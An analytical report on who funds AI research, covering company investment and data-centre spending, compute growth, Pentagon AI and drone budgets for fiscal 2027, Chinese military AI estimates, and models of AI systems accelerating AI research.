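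Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies held the record, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Universities still wrote most of the papers. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose only from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

Of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI listed as notable for 2025, companies working alone produced over 90% and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of them. The list favours models that break records, so it underrepresents university research on theory and small models. But companies also do basic research. For example, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

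Public funding was much smaller. American agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, no more than Google's parent company Alphabet had spent on one subsidiary, DeepMind, in 2019. American public contracts and grants for AI totalled about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, while private investment in American AI companies was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. In China, by contrast, state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

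### Investment in AI and robotics companies

Worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025, an average of about 36% a year, according to Stanford HAI. Investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, then more than doubled in 2025. Training compute for the leading models kept growing throughout, so total investment is a poor guide to research effort.

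One reason is that it includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners and may not fund any research. Private investment, such as venture capital, came to $344.7 billion. That money reaches AI companies, but they also spend it on marketing and serving customers. Much of it went to a few firms, including $40 billion that OpenAI raised in one round.

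Robotics companies seem to have attracted much less. The only one in Stanford HAI's list of major deals for 2025 is Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose AI models to control robots. It raised $600 million, about 1.5% of what OpenAI raised in that round. A reliable total for robotics is hard to calculate because some of the money is counted in other figures, such as Amazon's capital expenditure, which includes robots. There is no sign of a similar boom in sales of industrial robots. Worldwide installations hardly grew in 2024, and they fell in the United States, Germany and Italy.

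### How spending leads to more spending

An AI company uses money from customers and investors to buy or rent computing power, some of which it uses to run experiments and train larger models. If the new models are better, more people pay to use them and investors expect higher profits, so the company can afford more computing power. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, but in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, so that it could spend more on computing power and staff.

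Scaling laws made investors more confident that this would work. They are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's errors to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. A simple version is:

error = E + k / C^b

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and k and b are constants. A company can estimate the constants by training a series of small models, then predict how well a much more expensive model will do before paying for it.

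The formula predicts errors in tasks such as guessing the next word, not what customers will pay for. It also implies that steady progress requires exponential growth in computing. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing removes about 11% of the removable error, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern since September 2024, with the best score on its index of model capabilities rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while training compute has grown fivefold each year. The straight line depends partly on how Epoch AI built the scale, so it does not prove that usefulness grows at a constant pace.

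Better models have clearly attracted more money. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and a year later its revenue was running at $1 billion a year. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) tracked the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They think much of the latest rise came from coding agents, which in late 2025 became good enough for many more uses.

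Run rates make a fast-growing company look bigger than its accounts do. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was just over $11.5 billion. Annualized, that is about $46 billion, while its reported run rate at the end of July was $65 billion. Anthropic also counts the full price as revenue when a cloud company resells its models, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share.

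Some of the money circulates among the same companies. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of extra pre-tax income, mainly from its Anthropic investments. Such a gain reflects what investors think Anthropic is worth, and could turn into a loss if they decided it was worth less.

### Capital expenditure in 2026

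Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres that AI companies use. Their combined capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The figures for Microsoft's quarter in this table are the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth in a year | Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) |
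|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 45 | About 30% | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 210 | 84% | 720–740 |

The companies' own statements support the larger figures. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors he still expected the company to spend $220 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. Its results, summarised in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), imply that it bought $210.7 billion of property and equipment in the twelve months to September, 82% more than in the previous twelve. Google gave investors the same quarterly figure that appears in the table.

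Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, while Amazon's forecast covers only cash, so the quarterly total and the forecasts measure slightly different things. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Their forecasts would leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, and Google and Meta alone would need to spend at least $112 billion of that to reach their forecasts. With leases included, the total for the year could therefore exceed $740 billion.

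Congress appropriated $145.9 billion for defence R&D for all of fiscal 2026, which is less than these companies spent on lasting assets in three months, though not all of those assets are for research.

### Research and serving customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference (running trained models for users). R&D made up almost three-quarters of the total. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so part of the year was projected. The documents also spread some research costs over several years, and Epoch AI assumed a two-year period. The estimate excludes Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products.

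OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its R&D money on the final training runs of models it released, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. Training a well-known model therefore costs far less than the research behind it.

As OpenAI gained customers, its use of computing for inference grew faster than its use for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the two used about equal amounts in 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, or a little over $8 billion for each use. Spending on research computing therefore rose by about two-thirds in a year, while spending on inference more than quadrupled. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic, which had fewer customers,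 spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Leading laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI chips for research. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI division add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. That is 36% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world. If the five laboratories used half of their computing for research, as OpenAI did, that research used less than a fifth of the world total. Other companies and universities do some research with the rest, but the $720 billion of capital expenditure is not a measure of AI research spending.

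### Growth in computing

Published growth rates for AI computing range from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year, mainly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations used to train a notable AI model | 4.4-fold | Since 2010 |
| Calculations used to train a leading language model | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold so far | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
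| Computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |

The third figure comes from Stanford HAI and the others from Epoch AI. The count of all chips sold is a running total that starts in 2022, so it grew very fast at first, as Price's total for physics papers may have done. It also includes some chip makers only from 2024. The quarterly figure is a better guide to the current pace, and its growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023.

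Leading developers increased training compute by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the chips companies bought have provided about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

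In earlier decades, according to Douglas and Verstyuk, falling prices drove the growth in training compute. Companies' spending now drives most of it, so growth depends much more on whether they can keep raising their budgets.

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year while the supply of new computing grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, the largest training run's share of new computing doubles every year, so a share that started at 1% would pass 100% within seven years. According to Epoch AI, training runs have also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, but runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. Training runs for leading models may reach that length in about 2027.

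### What slower spending would do

The amount of new computing that companies can buy depends on their spending and on what each dollar buys. If spending grows at the rate s and performance per dollar at the rate p, new computing each year multiplies by:

(1 + s) × (1 + p)

With spending growing 84% a year and chips improving 35% per dollar, each year adds about 2.5 times as much new computing as the year before (1.84 × 1.35). If spending growth falls to 20%, the figure is 1.6. The 35% is cautious, since Epoch AI's estimate before adjusting for inflation, which matches the spending figures better, is 45%.

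| Yearly growth in spending | New computing each year if chips improve by 35% | New computing each year if chips improve by 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 37% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| None | 1.35 times | 1.45 times |

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. That would be only 37% more than the midpoint of their forecasts for 2026, so the supply of new computing would grow more slowly than it does now. After five years, the amount of new computing added each year would be about 95 times as large if it grew 2.5 times a year, but about 11 times as large if it grew 1.6 times a year.

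The calculation assumes that chips take up a constant share of capital expenditure, although companies also buy land, buildings and, in Amazon's case, satellites. It counts only the computing added each year, not older chips still in use. It treats the two growth rates as independent, but chip makers might cut their prices if demand weakened, or improve their chips more slowly if their income fell. The chip figures are for rated performance, which real programs often don't reach. The 84% comes from one quarter and four companies. Even so, the result of 2.5 matches what Epoch AI found for chip sales.

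### Cash and debt

The cloud companies used to pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. It projected that capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures for that quarter roughly match this projection. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they generated, although a European fine and a build-up of stock made Google's shortfall larger. Over twelve months the four companies still had $62.4 billion left after capital expenditure, 70% less than a year earlier.

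These companies remain profitable because they spread the cost of equipment over its working life. Google expects its servers to last six years, so if it spends $6 billion on them, it pays the cash at once but subtracts only about $1 billion a year from its profits. If the chips in them became obsolete after three years, Google would have overstated its profits for those years.

The five companies are also raising outside money through debt, share sales and large leases (FactSet, 2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Some obligations do not yet appear in capital expenditure. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

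Anthropic's financing is evidence that lenders will fund growth in advance. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments go towards repaying the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

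Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover most of the lenders' possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop growth in the near future. The argument is convincing for the next year or two. But suppliers are guaranteeing their own customers' debts, so a fall in demand for AI would both reduce their sales and leave them liable for those debts.

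### Electricity and building

Companies cannot get a finished data centre at short notice, however much they spend. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, whose paper *The finances of AI* estimates the upfront cost at about $38 billion. Microsoft recently cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

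Stanford HAI reports that AI data centres could draw about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year before and close to New York State's peak demand. The best chips do about ten times as much computing per watt as those of a decade ago, an improvement of about 26% a year. If new computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the power needed for each year's new chips still doubles. Developers also need land, permits and grid connections, and residents who oppose a data centre can delay or stop it. These constraints could slow growth even if investors remain willing to pay.

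### Whether revenue can sustain the growth

Demand for computing has been strong so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, despite record spending. Amazon (2026) announced that its cloud sales had grown by 39.3% in a year, the fastest rate in almost five years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of at least 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

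AI developers have also come closer to covering their computing costs with revenue. Epoch AI estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model in 2025, the company took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, before salaries and other running costs. Anthropic was in a stronger position in 2026, when it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, less than its second-quarter revenue.

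But the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion, is only about a seventh of what the four big companies expect to invest in 2026. Those companies also use their data centres for other things, such as advertising and ordinary cloud services, and they will use the equipment for years. Still, Amazon's capital expenditure is growing much faster than its cloud sales, which can't continue indefinitely. Investors have begun to worry. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its October results, and Alphabet's dropped sharply after it reported slower growth and a cash shortfall.

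You and Bye see two plausible explanations for the revenue growth of 2026. Coding agents may have caused a single surge that will fade once most potential customers have adopted them, or each improvement in the models may open new markets and cause another surge. Growth may have slowed during the year, because the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye consider those dates too uncertain to rely on.

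By You and Bye's deliberately naive calculation, AI revenue would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. Revenue growth therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the whole economy, and growth in spending on computing would eventually have to slow too. If that spending then grew by 3% a year and computing power per dollar kept rising by 35% to 45% a year, the computing power added each year would grow by about 40% to 50% annually. That growth would still be exponential, but it would depend on chip makers continuing to find improvements.

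## 2017 to 2026: military spending on AI and autonomy rises again

When the Pentagon began to spend heavily on AI again, companies already led the field. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people and vehicles in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The project paid companies to adapt image recognition methods that companies and universities had already developed, whereas DARPA in the 1960s had paid laboratories to develop a new field. Google was one of the companies working on Maven, but in 2018 it decided not to renew its contract after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter. Other companies continued the work, and the software company Palantir now has a contract worth up to about $1.3 billion for the system that grew out of the project.

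DARPA continued to fund research, and in September 2018 it announced AI Next, a plan to invest more than $2 billion over several years, partly in software that could explain its decisions and cope with unfamiliar situations. Some of the money was for research programmes already under way, so the increase in spending was smaller than the announced total.

The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and about $1.8 billion in 2024. Spending therefore grew about 15% a year, doubling about every five years. The service's earlier figure of $2.5 billion for 2021 seems to have included $1.7 billion for autonomous systems, so the apparent fall between 2021 and 2024 comes only from a change of definition.

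For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The request is over seven times the 2024 figure for AI, but most of it is for vehicles. It includes $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and about $1.2 billion for software to make different systems work together.

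### The request for 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. Of this, $1.1 trillion was to come from annual appropriations, and the other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. Congress had used reconciliation in July 2025 to give the Pentagon about $150 billion.

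The Pentagon's largest request for autonomy was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it set up in 2025 to speed up the purchase of cheap drones. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of R&D programmes, shows that the group received $225.9 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular request, and the other 98% depended on reconciliation.

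The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the reconciliation money for drones into five parts:

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.9 |
| Defending more than 250 sites, and troops, against drones | 14.4 |
| A supply network for drones, including leased sites and containers | 13.5 |
| Software and testing to make autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
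| Training, staff and exercises | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion for software, about 8% of the total, is clearly aimed at developing autonomy. Some of the money for defence against drones may also pay for new technology, but the overview mostly describes equipment and its use.

All $54.6 billion was nevertheless in the R&D account. When DefenseScoop asked why, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that drones now change within weeks, so the Pentagon would buy several small batches instead of one large lot of a fixed design. "You can buy items with research and development," he said. American budget rules may allow this, but the OECD counts work as R&D only if it aims at new knowledge, so buying a drone for ordinary use does not qualify.

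The other very large request was $46 billion for government-owned AI computing. It would pay for data centres in the United States and abroad, and for portable computing that troops could take into the field. The Pentagon had been buying clusters of graphics processors separately for different offices, which it considered wasteful. Although the $46 billion was for several years, it is less than Google's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

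This money buys computers and does not appear among the Pentagon-wide R&D programmes. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports $4.2 billion for the plan in the procurement account, all of it dependent on reconciliation. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and supercomputers, which is probably part of the $46 billion.

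MeriTalk gives a larger total of $58.5 billion, but this adds joint command systems, which pass information between the armed services. It also includes $6.8 billion to build AI into military equipment and office work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, the $6.8 billion would pay for applying both commercial AI and the Pentagon's own.

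### How much pays for science and technology

The Pentagon sorts R&D by how close the work is to a finished weapon. Aerospace America lists six stages, from basic research to improving systems already in service. The Pentagon calls the first three (basic research, applied research and advanced technology development) "science and technology". The 2026 figures here include money from the 2025 reconciliation law.

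| | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 request ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Applied research | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Advanced technology development | 9.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| Science and technology | 18.7 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| All R&D | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |
| Science and technology as a share of R&D | 13.0% | 13.2% | 7.5% |

The Pentagon asked for 63% more R&D money than in 2026 but 8% less for science and technology. Funding for basic and applied research together would fall by a fifth. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reported a larger cut, of $4.5 billion, which does not match the Pentagon's tables. It also suggested that technology companies might make up for some of the cut by paying for more research themselves. They have plenty of money for AI, but less reason to pay for basic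 research whose results their competitors could use.

Much of the growth in the R&D request comes from two programmes, the drone group and a fund for strengthening military suppliers. The fund would rise from $11.3 billion to $41.8 billion and pay for things like mining rare metals and making parts for rocket motors. Without these two programmes, the request would have risen by 24% instead of 63%.

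In 2026 the Army had three research programmes named for artificial intelligence and machine learning, one at each stage of science and technology, with $68 million between them. It requested no money for any of them for 2027. There is no reason in the list, and the Army may have moved the work into programmes with other names. But its total request for science and technology also fell, from $4.2 billion to $2.9 billion.

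DARPA did better, with a request of $5.0 billion compared with $4.8 billion in 2026. Both figures are for the agency's whole R&D budget, which covers biology, materials and aircraft as well as AI and autonomy.

### What happened to the request

Congress was doubtful about the reconciliation money from the start. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senior senators on the appropriations committee did not expect a second reconciliation bill for defence. The same month, the Pentagon said it might cut expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone budget (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

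By August, three of the four congressional committees that handle the defence budget had written their bills, and none had included any of the $350 billion. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) listed the drone group as losing the most. Republicans were also working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

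In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation to mass-produce drones (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). A few days later, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for it (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

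The Senate committee moved some of the requests into its regular bill instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists nearly $69 billion that the Pentagon had wanted through reconciliation, much of it for munitions. It includes an additional $3 billion for the drone group, spread across the armed services. The group would get $4 billion if this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, and $3 billion if it does not. That is 5% to 7% of what the Pentagon asked for, but 13 to 18 times what the group received in 2026. The House committee's bill gives the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*.

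Neither bill has become law. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October under a stopgap act that runs until 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). On 8 December the House committee released a bill that would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027 (House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The bill would also provide full-year money for military construction, veterans and Congress, but not for defence R&D. The House published a defence policy bill the same day, but such bills authorise spending without providing the money.

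A long stopgap would be especially awkward for the drone group. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's regular appropriations, but the Pentagon's tables add up only if all of the group's 2026 money came from the 2025 reconciliation law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that stopgaps do not extend programmes funded this way. Unless Congress makes an exception, the group may have to rely on money left from 2025 until a full defence bill passes.

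The committee also argues that one-off money is a poor way to build up military technology. Companies invest in research and factories when they expect steady orders, and a single large payment doesn't give them that expectation. The economic studies of defence R&D partly support this, since private research rose for a few years after an increase in defence money and later fell. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's one-off money to contracts or other specific uses. Even if Congress had approved all $54.6 billion, much of it would probably not have reached companies in 2027.

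### Comparing military and company money

The Senate bill provides $203 billion for defence R&D. This is about 40% more than regular R&D appropriations for 2026, but about 3% less than the Pentagon's total R&D funding that year, which included one-off reconciliation money. The growth rate of defence R&D therefore depends on whether that money is included.

The $203 billion is also slightly less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026. But defence R&D pays for engineers, prototypes and tests of aircraft, missiles and satellites, and only an unknown part of it involves AI. The companies bought chips, buildings and power equipment, only partly for research. The comparison therefore does not show that the companies do four times as much research as the military.

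Research budgets are a better comparison, though still a rough one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent a little over $8 billion on computing for research in 2025. That excludes salaries, but is still more than DARPA requested for research on all subjects in 2027. Classified programmes could narrow the gap. The Pentagon requested $58.7 billion for classified R&D in 2027, but didn't say how much of it is for AI.

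### The Pentagon as a customer

In earlier decades, industry used AI research funded by DARPA. Today's language models, by contrast, were developed by companies for civilian customers, and the armed forces began buying them afterwards.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to develop military uses for their models. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it signed. That $2 million came from the R&D budget, although OpenAI had already developed the underlying models with money from other sources.

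Such contracts are too small to have much influence on what the companies research. The full $200 million would have been about 0.3% of Anthropic's reported yearly revenue rate in July 2026. The military can still affect AI research, for instance by giving a company access to secret data or showing other governments that the company's models are safe to buy.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how difficult it is to depend on a supplier that has other customers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

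According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

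The government's argument could apply to any company that keeps control of a model after selling access to it. Owning the data centres, as the $46 billion plan proposed, would not end the Pentagon's dependence on such companies, because it would still need models to run in them. It could train its own, but it would have to compete with the companies for researchers. It could also use models that anyone can download and run, but these are usually some months behind the best.

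### How grant calls steer university research

Military money still matters to universities. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the Pentagon presents this money to AI researchers. They closely read its calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023 to see how it described research problems and the intended uses of the results.

Many funding calls labelled as basic research also described how the work would help soldiers fight. Basic research is supposed to seek knowledge without a particular use in mind, so Widder and colleagues think the label hides the work's purpose. A researcher can then treat a problem in computer vision, for example, as pure science and avoid the moral questions that a weapons project would raise.

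They also found that a call would praise recent progress in a military technology, then name a remaining problem that justified more research. Once researchers had made progress on that problem, a later call would present another. Funding can continue this way for a long time without the technology ever working as promised. Roland and Shiman's history of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme contains similar promises, though that programme lost its funding when the results disappointed.

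Widder and colleagues describe the influence between military funders and researchers as mutual. Officials write funding calls around methods that already excite researchers, and researchers then describe their work in terms that suit the call. This makes the effect of military funding hard to isolate.

The study is evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not of what the researchers would have done otherwise, because it did not compare them with similar researchers who had other funding. Some may have added a paragraph about soldiers to a proposal they already wanted to write. The Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues studied are stronger evidence that the wording of a call matters, since small companies patented more when the Air Force was less specific. But those companies were developing products, and the result may not apply to university researchers.

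Military funding for basic research may also be shrinking. The Pentagon requested $2.1 billion for 2027 across all sciences, $207 million less than the regular 2026 appropriation, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The Army's proposed cuts include its main programme of university research, which would fall from $105 million in 2026 to $63 million.

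### What China spends

China publishes no figure for military spending on AI, so researchers have to estimate it from scattered documents. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, put the military part of China's public AI research at between $300 million and $2.7 billion in 2018. The range is wide because they had to guess both how much China spends on defence research and how much of that goes to AI.

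Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) looked at purchases instead. For *Harnessed Lightning*, they searched more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it, similar in scale to American spending at the time. The records leave out secret purchases, which probably include many of the most advanced systems. The count also relies on contract descriptions, and suppliers may use the term "AI" loosely.

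These two estimates do not give a growth rate, because the first covers research and the second covers equipment. More recently, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, but did not estimate total spending. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most contracts, but most of the organisations that won at least two were younger companies with no declared state ownership. China's armed forces therefore also seem to be turning to commercial suppliers.

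China's total military spending is uncertain too. It announced a defence budget of about $245 billion for 2025, an increase of 7.2%. The Pentagon estimates that China spends 40% to 90% more than it announces, which for 2024 meant between $330 billion and $450 billion. That range spans $120 billion, many times more than any published estimate of what China's armed forces spend on AI. Comparison is harder still because a Chinese engineer usually costs less than an American one, so the same number of dollars buys more research there.

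Chinese state-backed funds have also invested heavily in civilian AI companies, some of which sell to the armed forces. Counting all of this investment as military spending would greatly exaggerate the total, but excluding it all would omit research that the military can use. The same problem arises in the United States, where the Pentagon now buys models that private investors paid to develop.

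## 2024 to 2026: AI systems take part in AI research

The number of people a laboratory could hire used to limit its research effort, but by 2026 AI systems were doing some of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If AI can do researchers' work, improvements in AI add to the effort behind further improvements, and growth depends less on how fast laboratories can hire.

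### Effort that rises with the technology

In the equation used for chips, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, λ stands for the returns to research effort R and φ for the feedback from past progress. For AI software, A can stand for efficiency, meaning how much a model achieves with a given amount of computing. Suppose that AI systems do the research, and that software twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers. Then R = cA, where c is a constant, and the equation becomes:

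dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(λ + φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = δ c^λ A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as the software improves and growth is slower than exponential. If λ + φ is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If λ + φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the three cases look like this:

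| λ + φ | Growth | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Slower than exponential | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | Exponential | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Hyperbolic | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the last case, infinitely many doublings would occur within 7.7 years, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth before then.

Past growth can help show which case applies. When a technology and the research effort behind it both grow steadily, λ/(1 − φ) equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. If φ is below 1, λ + φ is above 1 exactly when this ratio is above 1. So once a technology could do its own research, its growth would turn hyperbolic if it had been improving faster than effort grew. For chips the ratio was about 5 (35% divided by 7%), but people still had to design each new chip, so the number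 of researchers did not rise with chip density.

### Fixed computing and slow experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a laboratory's R&D compute (the computing power it uses for research) stays fixed while AI labour rises with A, only the labour part feeds back. Growth is then hyperbolic only if φ is above 0.45. Software must also have been improving at least 1.8 times (about 1/0.55) as fast as total research effort grew. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour and computing as about equally important, which raises the thresholds to 0.5 and 2. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula has a much larger labour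 exponent, 0.8, but they took it from ordinary research companies.

These exponents are modelling assumptions more than measurements, and φ is even harder to estimate. Estimating it requires long records of research effort and software efficiency, which the leading laboratories mostly keep private. The evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) saw Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's observation is a reason to doubt that φ is very low, though outsiders can't check it.

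Greenblatt's formula may also overstate progress, because it assumes labour can replace computing without limit. It implies that a million AI researchers sharing one chip would still get a lot done. If every idea needs a test of a certain size, a fixed amount of computing limits useful research effort. Once AI labour reaches that limit, R stops rising and, with φ below 1, growth slows, as it would have if chip companies had frozen their research effort.

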